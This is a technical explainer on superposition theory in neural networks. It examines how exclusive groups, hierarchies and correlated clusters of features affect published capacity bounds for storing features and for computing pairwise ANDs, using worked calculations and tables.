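# How exclusive and correlated features change what a neural network layer can compute

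## What the capacity results assume about features that occur together

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of d neurons therefore converts each input into a list of d numbers, called activations, which is equivalent to a point in d-dimensional space. The number d is the width of the layer.

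People who study the insides of trained networks usually describe these points in terms of features. A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input that the network represents, such as "the month is May" or "the text is in French". It is active on every input that has the property. Networks appear to hold far more features than they have neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The researchers who made that count thought they had probably missed most of the model's interpretable features. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has neurons, using overlapping directions.

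Several theorems quantify the limits of superposition. Most of them allow any small set of features to be active at once, but real features are related to each other. "The month is May" rules out "the month is June", "the animal is a poodle" implies "the animal is a dog", and "the text mentions a goalkeeper" tends to occur with "the text mentions a penalty". Whether these relationships change the theorems depends on what the theorems assume. The assumption is usually called "independence", but that word covers at least three different conditions.

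### Directions that overlap

In the standard model each feature k has a direction φ_k, a fixed list of d numbers. The activations on an input x are the sum of the directions of the active features:

a(x) = Σ_k φ_k f_k(x), where f_k(x) is 1 if feature k is active on x and 0 if not.

A later layer (or a researcher) can check for a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with or without a threshold after it. This sum is the feature's read-off. If all the feature directions were at right angles to each other, every read-off would be exactly 1 or 0. But a d-dimensional space can hold only d such directions. With more than d features, some directions overlap, and the read-off for one feature includes small contributions from other active features, an error called interference.

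In the smallest interesting case, three features fit into two dimensions as long as no input activates all three. Each feature can be represented by an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. An input is the sum of the arrows of its active features, and projecting that sum onto a feature's arrow gives the feature's reading. The reading is 1 for a feature that is active alone, and each other active feature subtracts 1/2. Feature A's reading is therefore 1/2 when A and B are active, −1/2 when only B is, and −1 when B and C are. A threshold at 1/4 classifies all of these cases correctly. When A, B and C are all active, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as when no feature is active.

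The active set of an input is the set of features active on it, and the allowed active sets are those the data can produce. Most theorems describe the allowed active sets with a single number, the sparsity limit s, which is the largest number of features that can be active at once. In the example, the arrows work for s = 2 and fail for s = 3.

No arrangement of directions eliminates interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves a version of a classical inequality: if m features share d dimensions and each read-off returns 1 for its own feature, the squared interference between two features, averaged over all pairs, is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The three arrows reach this floor, which for them is 1/4. When m is much larger than d, the floor is about 1/d, so a typical pair interferes by about 1/√d. In seven checks at different sizes, Borobia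 and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05 per cent of the floor with the best linear read-off.

### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer stores a feature if some read-off recovers it. A layer can store many more features than it has dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. For a fixed sparsity limit, a width that is a constant multiple of log m is enough to store m features.

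The width a layer needs grows faster with s, the number of features active at once, than with m, the total number of features, and how much faster depends on how the features are read. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, classical results need a width of order s log(m/s), but the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. A neuron in the next layer cannot do this because it takes only one weighted sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if each feature must be read by a single linear function, the required width grows almost with the square of s. A width of order s² log m is sufficient, and a width of order (s²/log s) · log(m/s) is necessary.

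Both halves of the proof depend on interference adding up. The upper bound uses random directions for which any two features interfere by less than ε/s, so with at most s features active, the total error on any read-off stays below ε. For a million features with ten active and a tolerated error of 1/2, the paper's explicit formula gives about 22,700 dimensions (a hand calculation, assuming an even chance that a random draw works). With twenty active, it gives about four times as many.

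For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that if a layer is too narrow, some feature has at least 2s others that each interfere with it by more than ε/s. At least s of these interfere in the same direction. When those s features are active together, the error exceeds ε, which is a contradiction. This last step works only because every set of s features is allowed to be active together. If those s features could never occur together, the contradiction would not follow.

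The same lower bound holds for yes-or-no features, even though their read-off can tolerate moderate errors because it only has to land on the correct side of a threshold, and adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not help either, provided s is below √m.

Computing features is different from storing them. A layer computes a new feature when a read-off can recover from its activations something that no read-off could recover before, such as whether two input features are both active. Computation in superposition means computing more new features in a layer than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the gap between storing and computing as a separate part of the theory, because the resources needed to store a set of features can be a very poor guide to the resources needed to compute them.

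### Pairwise ANDs on shared neurons

The standard test case is the pairwise-AND task, in which a layer receives m input features and computes, for many or all pairs, whether both features are active. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. A neuron with weight 1 on both inputs and a bias of −1 outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing all pairs of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons.

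*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to share neurons among pairs of features. It requires every read-off to be within ε of the true 0 or 1 on every allowed input. This condition is stricter than separability, because features that a threshold can only just separate may have an AND that no later layer can separate.

Each input feature connects to each neuron at random, with probability p = (log m)²/√d and weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. Each neuron therefore receives input from a random subset of the features. Its output is the number of active features in that subset minus one, or zero if none is active, so it is positive only when at least two are active. The readout for the AND of features A and B averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both, of which there are about p²d = (log m)⁴.

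Everything that goes wrong comes from other active features that happen to sit in the same subsets.

- If A and B are both active, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1, as it should. It outputs more when its subset also contains a third active feature.
- If only A is active, the answer should be 0, but a neuron fires anyway when a third active feature is in its subset. Each such feature is there with probability p.
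- If neither is active, a neuron fires only when two other active features are both in its subset. Any given pair is there with probability p², which is much smaller.

Hänni and colleagues show that the error is at most of order s²(log m)²/√d in the first two cases and s³(log m)⁴/d in the last. Both bounds shrink as the layer widens, and a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² brings them below ε.

The average errors are smaller than these bounds. If t other features are active, each neuron in the average overshoots by an expected tp when one or both of A and B are active, and by about t(t − 1)p²/2 when neither is. With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each pair shares about 25 neurons. The read-off for "A and B" then averages about 0.10 when A and two unrelated features are active, and about 0.007 when three unrelated features are active but neither A nor B is. But 25 neurons is a small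 sample, so some of the billions of possible combinations will have far larger errors. The powers of log m in the theorem come from requiring a small error for every combination at once.

Shi and colleagues point out that (log m)⁸, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Using one neuron per pair of features would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. With ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to one, the formula requires more than that. The theorem describes how the required number of neurons grows, but it is a poor guide to the size of any actual layer.

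The designer draws the wiring at random once, and the error bound then holds for every set of up to s active features. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how often A occurs, or how often A and C occur together.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that even a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. The read-off depends on whether the weights from A and B to each neuron have the same sign. This complicates interpretability, because a successful read-off can find a feature that the network never uses.

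### Where √m and m^(2/3) come from

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate, but inside a real network the inputs would already be in superposition. Theorem 2 of the same paper covers that case. The m features arrive in d dimensions along nearly perpendicular directions, and the layer reads each one off before applying the random wiring. Both steps are linear, so they merge into one set of weights. The width in the theorem is of order √m/ε², up to powers of log m, but the width in the paper's abstract for this one-layer task is of order m^(2/3).

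The larger figure comes from Theorem 8, which is about deep networks. There the network simulates a circuit with m logic gates at each stage, where each stage feeds the next. Errors could grow exponentially if AND layers followed one another directly, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each one. The correction layer reads each feature, writes a pattern of +1s and −1s for that feature onto about √(d/s) randomly chosen neurons, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number.

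Rounding works only if the interference arriving at a neuron stays below 1/3. About m/√(sd) features write to any one neuron, each with a small error. The errors have random signs, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. For a fixed s and errors of about 1/√d, the sum is of order √m/d^(3/4), which is small only when d exceeds m^(2/3). The full theorem gives a width of order m^(2/3)·s², up to powers of log m. It holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most s features active at every stage. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument for it is a sketch with draft supporting material.

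Following the sketch of Theorem 2 literally produces much the same sum, and a hand calculation then gives m^(2/3) for the single layer too. This may be why the abstract gives the larger figure. The smaller figure still holds, because a corollary on random Gaussian weights in the same paper allows m to be any fixed power of d, with the inputs in superposition and exactly s of them active.

### The price of choosing the outputs

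Adler and Shavit made the task harder by requiring the network to compute the AND of exactly the m′ pairs in a given ordered list. It must also write the answers back in superposition, in the same narrow width, so the next layer can use them. The same architecture must work for every possible list, with only its parameters changing.

They prove that the parameters then take at least order m′ log m′ bits for almost all of the lists. This is a counting bound, which follows from the number of different functions the network must be able to implement. If the network has a fixed number of square layers of width d, and each parameter takes a constant number of bits, the parameters hold order d² bits in total. The width must therefore be at least of order √(m′ log m′), which means a network of width d can compute at most order d²/log d features of this kind. The bound on parameters weakens to order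 m′ bits if the outputs can appear in any order, the list covers at most half of all pairs and the network may make some errors.

For the upper bound, Adler and Shavit give an explicit construction with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′(log m′)² parameters. The preprint's abstract gives this construction a smaller width, √(m′ log m′), which would match the lower bound. However, the theorems in the body and the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026 both give √m′ · log m′, which leaves a gap of √(log m′) between the bounds. For a million outputs, with base-2 logarithms and all constants set to one, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000, compared with a million for one neuron per output.

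The construction gives most outputs their own channel, a small random set of neurons to which the layer writes both inputs in the pair. If both inputs are active, they sum to 2 in the channel, and a bias of −1 reduces this to 1. The channels overlap, which creates noise that the construction removes by averaging and then applying a threshold. Inputs used in more than m′^(1/4) outputs would be written to too many channels, so Adler and Shavit handle them separately, with random codes similar to the subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

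The finished network makes no errors on inputs with at most two active features, but that is a severe limit. To allow v active features, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network on random halves of the inputs, which multiplies the width by a factor of order v · 2^v · log m. For ten active features out of a million, rough arithmetic puts that factor at about 200,000, which cancels the saving in width.

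Hänni and colleagues compute all m(m − 1)/2 pairs with a width of √m or less, although the counting bound for a list of that length is somewhat above m. The two results differ in what they count as part of the network. Hänni and colleagues use the same layer whichever pairs are wanted. All the information about which pair is which is in the read-offs, one vector of d numbers per pair, and they don't count these as part of the network. Adler and Shavit do count this information, because their network has to output the selected answers in compressed form. They acknowledge that an earlier version of Hänni and colleagues' construction beats their bound, and attribute this to its leaving inputs and outputs outside superposition.

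*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives another case where computing seems to need no extra capacity. In the regime it studies, a layer tolerates up to about exp(d/(2cs)) features, where the constant c depends on how errors are counted and on the neurons' bias. c is 1 both for reliably recovering features and for reliably computing conjunctions, so computing a conjunction directly takes no more capacity than recovering its inputs. Setting the bias at the midpoint makes c four times as large for conjunctions, which reduces m features to m^(1/4). This doesn't contradict a counting bound, which comes from the number of functions the network must be able to switch between.

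### Three conditions under one name

Free combination means that every set of up to s features is an allowed active set. A set is allowed if it can occur at all, even on only one input in a billion.

Features are statistically independent when the chance that any one is active doesn't depend on which others are active. Many real features clearly don't meet this condition. For example, if the twelve features for the months each fired independently on one input in twelve, 35 per cent of inputs would have no month and 26 per cent would have two or more. Strictly speaking, independence is also incompatible with a sparsity limit, because the number of active features would sometimes exceed any limit below m.

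When a theorem uses uniform averaging, the network can be wrong on some fraction of the allowed inputs. Each allowed input counts equally toward the error, no matter how often it occurs in the data.

| Result | Which active sets must be allowed | How errors count |
|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer (Theorems 1 and 2) | Every set of up to s features | Error below ε on each one |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits (Theorem 8) | Every set that keeps the circuit at or below s active features throughout | A negligible fraction may fail |
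| Adler and Shavit, construction | Every set of up to two features | No errors |
| Adler and Shavit, counting bound with errors | Only the m′ listed pairs | A fixed fraction below one half may fail, counted uniformly |
| Garg and colleagues, both bounds | Every set of up to s features | Error below ε, or the correct side of a threshold, on each one |

Statistical independence of the features does not appear in the table. The main constructions assume free combination, and their probabilities refer to random weights. Independent firing is assumed mostly in experiments with trained toy models, where the researcher has to draw the training data from some distribution and independence is the simplest choice. A few theorems do need it. Shi and colleagues describe one about recurrent networks that must repeat an input after a delay. Its formula for the loss requires values at different times to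 be independent and has extra terms when they are correlated.

The one-layer guarantees therefore hold however strongly features are correlated, as long as at most s features are active at once. They also hold when some features exclude each other, because the guarantees cover every set of up to s active features, and exclusivity only rules out some of those sets. With fewer sets to handle, a narrower layer might be enough.

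Borobia and colleagues show that the average squared error of a linear read-off depends on the data only through how often each feature, and each pair of features, is active. For yes-or-no features, whether a threshold can always separate active from inactive cases depends only on which sets of features can be active together. Reweighting the data therefore changes the average error but not whether such a threshold exists.

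A small calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose features B and C each add 0.1 to the value read off for feature A, and each is active on a tenth of the inputs.

| How B and C occur | Average squared error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0022 | 0.2 |
| Never together | 0.0020 | 0.1 |
| Always together | 0.0040 | 0.2 |

Making B and C exclusive halves the worst error but barely changes the average. If they always occur together instead, the average error nearly doubles and the worst error stays the same. The same dependence between features can therefore have quite different effects on a theorem's worst-case guarantee and on the results of an experiment that minimises average loss.

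Uniform averaging also requires choosing which inputs to average over. In their counting bound for pairwise ANDs, Adler and Shavit average over exactly m′ inputs, one for each pair on the list, with only that pair active. If they averaged over all inputs with two active features, and the list covered only a small fraction of all pairs, most inputs would have the answer "no" everywhere. A network that always outputs zeros would then be right nearly all the time without any parameters. The bound requires that the two features in each listed pair can occur together, but it does not use inputs with more than two active features.

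The exempt fraction is harder to judge in the circuit theorem of Hänni and colleagues. If "negligible" has its usual meaning in cryptography, smaller than every inverse power of m, then for a fixed s no inputs are exempt once m is large enough, because there are only about m^s active sets and a negligible fraction of them is less than one set. If s grows with m, as the paper's appendix permits, many inputs can be exempt. Data with strong dependence between features may use only a small fraction of the active sets of size s, and the theorem does not rule out that all of those sets are exempt.

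## Exclusive groups, hierarchies and co-occurring clusters defined

Exclusive groups and hierarchies forbid some active sets. Co-occurring clusters forbid nothing and only make some sets more frequent.

An exclusive group is a set of features of which at most one is active on any input. If each input mentions at most one month, the twelve features from "the month is January" to "the month is December" form such a group. Twelve unrestricted features have 4,096 possible patterns of activity, but this group has only 13, one for each month and one for no month. "Exactly one" is a stronger condition, which Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015) treat as a separate relation in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*. It suits a classifier with a complete list of answers, but "at most one" suits the month features better because most texts don't mention a month.

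In a hierarchy, an active child implies an active parent. "The animal is a terrier" implies "the animal is a dog", which implies "there is an animal". A terrier without a dog, or a dog without an animal, is therefore impossible, which leaves four of the eight patterns of three features. Siblings, the children of the same parent, can still occur together. If "dog" has ten breeds below it, the hierarchy alone allows 1,025 patterns, because any combination of breeds can accompany an active "dog". If the breeds also exclude one another, only 12 remain. In *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, Deng, Ding and colleagues build an image classifier around hierarchy and exclusion, and give n + 1 as the number of legal states for a tree of n labels with exclusive siblings. Exclusion also passes down the tree, so if "dog" excludes "cat", "terrier" excludes "cat" too.

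A co-occurring cluster is a set of features that are active together more often than independent features with the same frequencies would be. For example, the features "the text mentions a goalkeeper", "the text mentions a penalty" and "the text mentions a referee" form a cluster because reports of football matches often mention all three. Any combination of the features can still be active, since an article about tax law can mention a penalty but no goalkeeper.

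For a single pair of features, all three relations can be placed on one scale, which measures how often the two features occur together. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) gives the limits of this scale. Two events can happen together at most as often as the rarer one happens, and they may never happen together unless their probabilities add up to more than 1, which forces some overlap. An exclusive pair is at the bottom of this range, and a parent and child are at the top because the child never occurs without the parent. Independent features occur together at a rate equal to the product of their frequencies, and a pair from a cluster lies between that product and the top.

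### Constraints and tendencies

Under a hard constraint, no input produces the forbidden set. Many relations between real features are only tendencies. In the classifier of Deng and colleagues, an illegal combination of labels has weight 0. Ding and colleagues replace the 0 with a number q between 0 and 1. The constraint is hard at q = 0 and disappears at q = 1, and in between the combination is unlikely but possible. They give the example of a lion, which is usually yellow but could be another colour. The softer model classified images better than the strict one, although this may partly be because it is easier to train.

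Any q above zero has the same effect as no constraint when a guarantee must cover every allowed input, but a very small q is almost as good as zero when the measure is average error.

Data often can't show whether two rare features are mutually exclusive or independent. Suppose each occurs on one input in a thousand. If they are independent, they coincide on one input in a million, and a sample of a million inputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no coincidence. Rejecting independence with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million inputs without a coincidence. No finite sample can rule out even rarer coincidences, so a claim of strict exclusivity has to rest on what the features mean.

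### Pairs and whole groups

If no two features in a set can be active together, at most one can be active at a time, so rules about pairs are enough to define an exclusive group. Hierarchies also consist of pairwise rules.

Clusters, by contrast, cannot be described by pairwise correlations alone. Suppose three features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, and each pair coincides on exactly 1 input in 10,000, as independence would give. All three could be active together on anything from no inputs to 1 in 10,000, whereas full independence gives 1 in a million. The triple can therefore occur 100 times as often as chance would give while every pairwise correlation is zero. The three arrows at 120 degrees fail only on the triple, so how often they fail depends on how often it occurs. A sparsity limit of two or more is also a condition on the whole group, because it forbids sets larger than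 the limit but allows every pair.

Weak pairwise correlations can also add up. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* reports a recording of 40 cells in a salamander's retina. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, and treating the cells as independent was a good approximation for many pairs. According to *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), the same approximation failed completely for the whole population.

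If n features each have frequency p and every pair has correlation ρ, the number of active features has variance np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 1,000 features and p = 0.01, ten are active on average. The standard deviation is 3.1 if the features are independent and 10.4 if every pair has a correlation of 0.01. A sparsity limit of 20 is more than three standard deviations above the average in the independent case but less than one in the correlated case, so many more inputs are likely to exceed it when the features are correlated.

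### Hard cases

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces one list of activations per token. The features "the current token is May" and "the current token is June" are exclusive because they can't both be true of the same token. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that such exclusivity is pervasive because a network's internal variables can take only one value at a time. For example, the sum of two digits can't be both 5 and 6. They propose a model in which features are exclusive within a group and independent between groups.

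The months are not exclusive over longer stretches of text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. Month names appeared together, and January appeared more often with February and December than with August.

Combining lines into blocks removes most of the exclusivity. Suppose no line mentions two months, May and June each appear in 1 per cent of lines, and the lines are unrelated. A block of 20 lines then contains both months 3.18 per cent of the time, compared with 3.32 per cent if the months appeared in blocks independently. If neighbouring lines share a topic, the rate can easily rise above chance.

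Whether features form an exclusive group or a cluster therefore depends on exactly what each feature represents. A network could represent both "the current token is May" and "the text has mentioned May". Features for the current token form an exclusive group, while features for earlier mentions can form a cluster. Similarly, Deng and colleagues apply their rules only to labels for the same object, because a photograph can show both a dog and a cat.

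Siblings in a hierarchy are often exclusive, but not always. Deng and colleagues point out that WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists "child", "male" and "female" under "person", and a girl is both a child and female. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates synthetic data in which exclusivity between siblings is set separately for each parent. Separating hierarchy from exclusivity also helps with borderline cases such as "terrier" and "spaniel". If even one crossbred dog has both labels, the active set containing both is allowed, so a worst-case guarantee has to cover it, even though the average error barely changes.

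Some features always occur together. A standard philosophical example is "has a heart" and "has kidneys", which supposedly apply to exactly the same animals. If two yes-or-no features have the same value on every input, they are one feature with two descriptions. A layer needs only one direction for them, and counting them as two would overstate its capacity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on features that always switch on together, but gave each feature its own random strength. Those features remain distinct because their strengths vary separately from input to input.

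Two features that nearly always occur together still count as two. If each has frequency 0.01 and their correlation is 0.99, each occurs without the other on about one input in 10,000. A network must tell them apart on those inputs to meet a worst-case guarantee, but failing to do so adds little to its average error.

### How often two features coincide

The covariance of two yes-or-no features is the probability that both are active minus the product of their frequencies. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation ρ. If both features have frequency p, each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and therefore

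P(both active) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Independent features coincide at the rate p², and the other term is the effect of dependence. Because a probability can't be negative, ρ has a lower limit. For p up to 1/2 the limit is −p/(1 − p), as *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) notes, and exclusive features are exactly at this limit. For two features that are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, the formula gives:

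| Relation | Correlation ρ | Inputs per million with both active |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | −0.0101 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 100 |
| Very weakly correlated | 0.0101 | 200 |
| Moderately correlated | 0.3 | 3,070 |
| Identical | 1 | 10,000 |

Two independent features at this frequency occur together on only 1 input in 10,000, so they are already nearly exclusive. Making them strictly exclusive removes those few coincidences and lowers their correlation only from 0 to about −0.0101. Positive correlation can have a much larger effect. A correlation of 0.3 raises the probability that both features occur to about 0.0031, some 31 times the independent rate.

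Shi and colleagues illustrate interference with two features that share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU recovers both correctly unless they are active together, when they cancel and both appear absent. The total squared error is therefore, on average, twice the probability that they coincide. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 for independent features and zero for exclusive ones. Extending the calculation to correlated features gives 0.0061 at ρ = 0.3. Storing only one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an error of 0.01, so sharing the dimension is better until the correlation reaches about 0.49.

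The table also shows that a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a hard constraint. Exclusive features with frequency 0.01 have a correlation of only about −0.01. Hierarchies can also produce weak correlations. If "terrier" has frequency 0.001 and "animal" has frequency 0.1, their correlation is only 0.095, even though every terrier is an animal. Studies of brain networks typically treat weak correlations, for example those below 0.3, as no connection, and that cutoff would miss both relations. Pohle and colleagues recommend measures that take the frequencies into account. One of them, Cole's coefficient, divides the covariance by the largest magnitude it could have, given its sign and the two frequencies. It is −1 for the exclusive pair and 1 for "terrier" and "animal".

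The effect of exclusivity depends heavily on how frequent the features are. In the data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the basic feature frequencies range from 0.0005 to 0.4. If two features each have a frequency of 0.0005, a correlation of 0.3 makes them coincide about 600 times as often as they would if independent, while exclusivity removes only one coincidence per four million inputs. If both have a frequency of 0.4, they coincide on 16 per cent of inputs when independent. Exclusivity reduces that rate to zero, while a correlation of 0.3 raises it only to 23 per cent.

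Exclusivity can also matter for rare features if the group is large. Among 100 independent features with frequency 0.01, each pair is active together on only 1 input in 10,000, but there are 4,950 pairs, so two or more features are active on 26 per cent of inputs. Exclusivity would prevent all of these collisions. A group of 100 is the largest exclusive group possible at this frequency, because the frequencies of its members can't add up to more than 1.

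Exclusivity can strengthen a worst-case guarantee by ruling out the sets of active features with the largest errors, however rare those sets are. Positive correlation leaves the guarantee unchanged at a given sparsity limit.

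## Does exclusivity weaken the lower bound on parameters?

Exclusive features only slightly reduce the number of parameters a network needs to compute pairwise ANDs, even though they give it fewer active sets to handle. The lower bound of Adler and Shavit depends on the logarithm of the number of usable pairs, and at least half of all pairs stay usable when the features form two or more exclusive groups of equal size.

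### Counting functions

Adler and Shavit treat a network as an architecture plus a string of parameter bits. Their argument has three premises:

- One architecture serves for every task. Given a parameter string and an input, it always produces the same output.
- There is a set U of allowed inputs and a family of functions on U. Any two functions in the family differ on at least one input in U.
- For every function in the family, some parameter string makes the architecture compute that function correctly on all of U.

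Two different functions can't share a parameter string, because they differ on some input and each string gives only one output for that input. So the network needs at least as many strings as functions. If the family has F functions and all strings have the same length, that length is at least log₂ F bits. For example, there are six ways to permute three categories, so a network that can implement any of them needs at least three parameter bits.

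In the published proof, Alice tells Bob which function she has in mind by sending him its parameter string. Bob runs the network on every input in U and recognises the function from the outputs. If the strings were shorter than log₂ F bits, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on neurons or activation functions, and the architecture doesn't even have to be computable.

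If strings can vary in length, a few functions can have very short ones, so the theorem covers only "almost all" functions in the family. Counting the short strings shows that fewer than one function in 1,000 can have a string more than 10 bits shorter than log₂ F. The bound also doesn't apply to a network that has to compute only one function, because the architecture itself could contain that function.

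For pairwise ANDs, the family consists of all ordered lists of m′ different pairs. If M pairs are usable, the number of bits is

log₂ F = log₂ C(M, m′) + log₂ m′!,

where C(M, m′) is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs out of M. The C(M, m′) term is the cost of choosing the pairs, and the m′! term is the cost of putting them in order. For 1,000 features, a list of 100,000 of the 499,500 pairs takes 1.88 million bits, or 18.8 bits per output, of which 3.6 go on the choice of pairs and 15.2 on their order.

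Converting the bound on bits into a bound on neurons again assumes square layers and a constant number of bits per parameter. With L layers and b bits per parameter, the width must be at least √(log₂ F/(bL)). For the list of 100,000 ANDs with 8-bit parameters, the width must be at least 484 with one layer and at least 121 with sixteen. If the matrices aren't square, a few neurons can have many parameters because each can connect to many inputs. The bound on neurons disappears if the parameters have unlimited precision.

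Adler and Shavit check that their construction meets the assumption about precision. Its weights are whole-number multiples of a constant, and large multiples are rare, so a variable-length code can store each weight in a constant number of bits on average. The network has to decode the weights when it runs.

### What changes when errors are allowed

If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs in U, two functions that differ on only a few inputs can have the same string. Adler and Shavit therefore look for a subfamily in which any two functions differ on more than a fraction 2ε of U, and count only the functions in it. Bob's computed outputs then differ from the right function on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, and from every other function in the subfamily on more than that. He can therefore identify the right function by picking the closest one, as in decoding an error-correcting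 code. The bound becomes the logarithm of the size of the subfamily.

For permutations of N inputs, the proof builds the subfamily greedily by choosing a permutation, discarding all others that differ from it on at most 2εN inputs, and repeating with those that remain. The resulting subfamily contains at least ((1 − 2ε)N)! permutations. For N = 1,000, the lower bound is 8,529 bits without errors, 6,567 bits if a tenth of the answers may be wrong, and 3,767 bits if a quarter may be.

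The proof for pairwise ANDs reduces the task to permutations. It fixes one set of m′ pairs and takes all orderings of that set as the family. Each of the m′ test inputs activates one listed pair, so exactly one output is 1, and the ordering determines which one. The bound is therefore log₂ ((1 − 2ε)m′)!, which does not contain the number of features.

### Two groups, ten groups and one group

Adler and Shavit count lists drawn from all pairs of features. The effect of exclusive groups follows from their formula by a hand calculation.

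Suppose the 1,000 features form two exclusive groups of 500. The AND of two features from the same group is then always false. The useful pairs take one feature from each group, which leaves 250,000. With ten groups of 100, there are 45 pairs of groups with 10,000 feature pairs each, or 450,000 in total. The lower bound per output is then:

| Outputs on the list | No groups | Two groups of 500 | Ten groups of 100 |
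|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.9 bits | 17.9 bits | 18.8 bits |
| 100,000 | 18.8 bits | 17.6 bits | 18.6 bits |
| 250,000 | 18.5 bits | 16.5 bits | 18.3 bits |

For short lists, g equal groups lower the bound by about log₂(g/(g − 1)) bits per output, which is one bit for two groups and 0.15 bits for ten. The reduction is larger for long lists because the usable pairs run out. With two groups, it reaches two bits when a list contains every useful pair. The effect on the minimum width is even smaller. For 100,000 outputs and a single layer of 8-bit parameters, two exclusive groups reduce it from 484 neurons to 469.

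Exclusivity weakens the bound substantially only if nearly all the features belong to one mutually exclusive group. With 990 features in that group and ten that combine freely, 9,945 pairs remain useful, and the bound for a short list drops by more than five bits per output.

These figures assume that the list contains only useful pairs. In the two-group case, if the list were drawn at random from all 499,500 pairs, about half of its outputs would be false on every input. Specifying such a list takes about 10 bits per output on average. The large apparent saving arises because about half of the outputs are constants, which the network doesn't have to compute.

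The error-tolerant bound is the same for two groups, ten groups or no groups, as long as enough useful pairs exist, because it needs only m′ pairs that can each be active alone. For 100,000 outputs with a tenth of the answers wrong, it is 1.19 million bits in each case. If exactly one feature in each of ten groups is always active, however, inputs with only two active features don't exist, and the proof would need different test inputs. The error-free count still works, because for any two useful pairs some allowed input activates one but not the other.

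Exclusivity weakens the bound more when the order of the outputs doesn't matter. In that case, only the choice of pairs has to be specified. For 100,000 outputs, this takes 3.6 bits per output without groups and 2.4 with two groups. For 250,000 outputs, it takes two bits per output without groups and none with two groups, because the outputs must then include every useful pair, which leaves only one possible choice.

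For unordered lists with errors, Adler and Shavit start from 2m′ usable pairs and construct many sets of m′ pairs that differ from each other in at least m′/2 places. Their construction gives roughly 0.18 bits per output and tolerates errors on less than an eighth of the inputs. Two groups of 500 have enough pairs for at most 125,000 outputs, about half as many as without groups. The ordered version seems closer to what a real network does, since a later layer's computation depends on which feature is which. But Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds may overstate the number of parameters needed for tasks where order doesn't matter.

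If all 1,000 features belong to a single exclusive group, every pairwise AND is false and computing them is trivial, but other tasks still require parameters. For example, a network might have to map each month to the next one, or to the month six months later. There are 12! ways to permute the twelve months, so an architecture that can implement any of them needs at least 29 parameter bits. For 1,000 categories, the minimum is the 8,529 bits calculated above, or about 33 neurons in a single layer of 8-bit parameters.

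The lower bound of order m log m bits still holds for a fully exclusive group, even with errors. The published theorem's corollary on permutations applies to any set U of inputs, including the m inputs that each activate one feature. Shi and colleagues state the result for exactly those inputs. Two neurons can be enough to give every category its own point in activation space, but the bits needed for an arbitrary reassignment must then come from the precision of the weights or from the read-offs.

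Some tasks on a single group need far more parameter bits than pairwise ANDs. If each output can be an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the active category, such as "the month has 31 days", then 1,000 categories allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ properties, and specifying each output takes 1,000 bits. Exclusivity does limit how many bits an output can need, because a lookup table with one bit per allowed active set is always enough. A single group of 1,000 has 1,001 allowed active sets, including the empty one, compared with 500,501 if up to two features can be active at once. Ten groups of 100 have about 10²⁰ allowed active sets, so the upper bound is too large to be useful in practice.

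### Rare pairs and average error

The calculations so far weight all inputs in U equally. Average error on real data weights them by frequency, and dependence between features can make these weights very uneven. The error-tolerant proof still works if we replace "share of the inputs" with "share of the probability". But functions that differ only on rare inputs then count as close together, so the subfamily of functions that are far apart may be much smaller.

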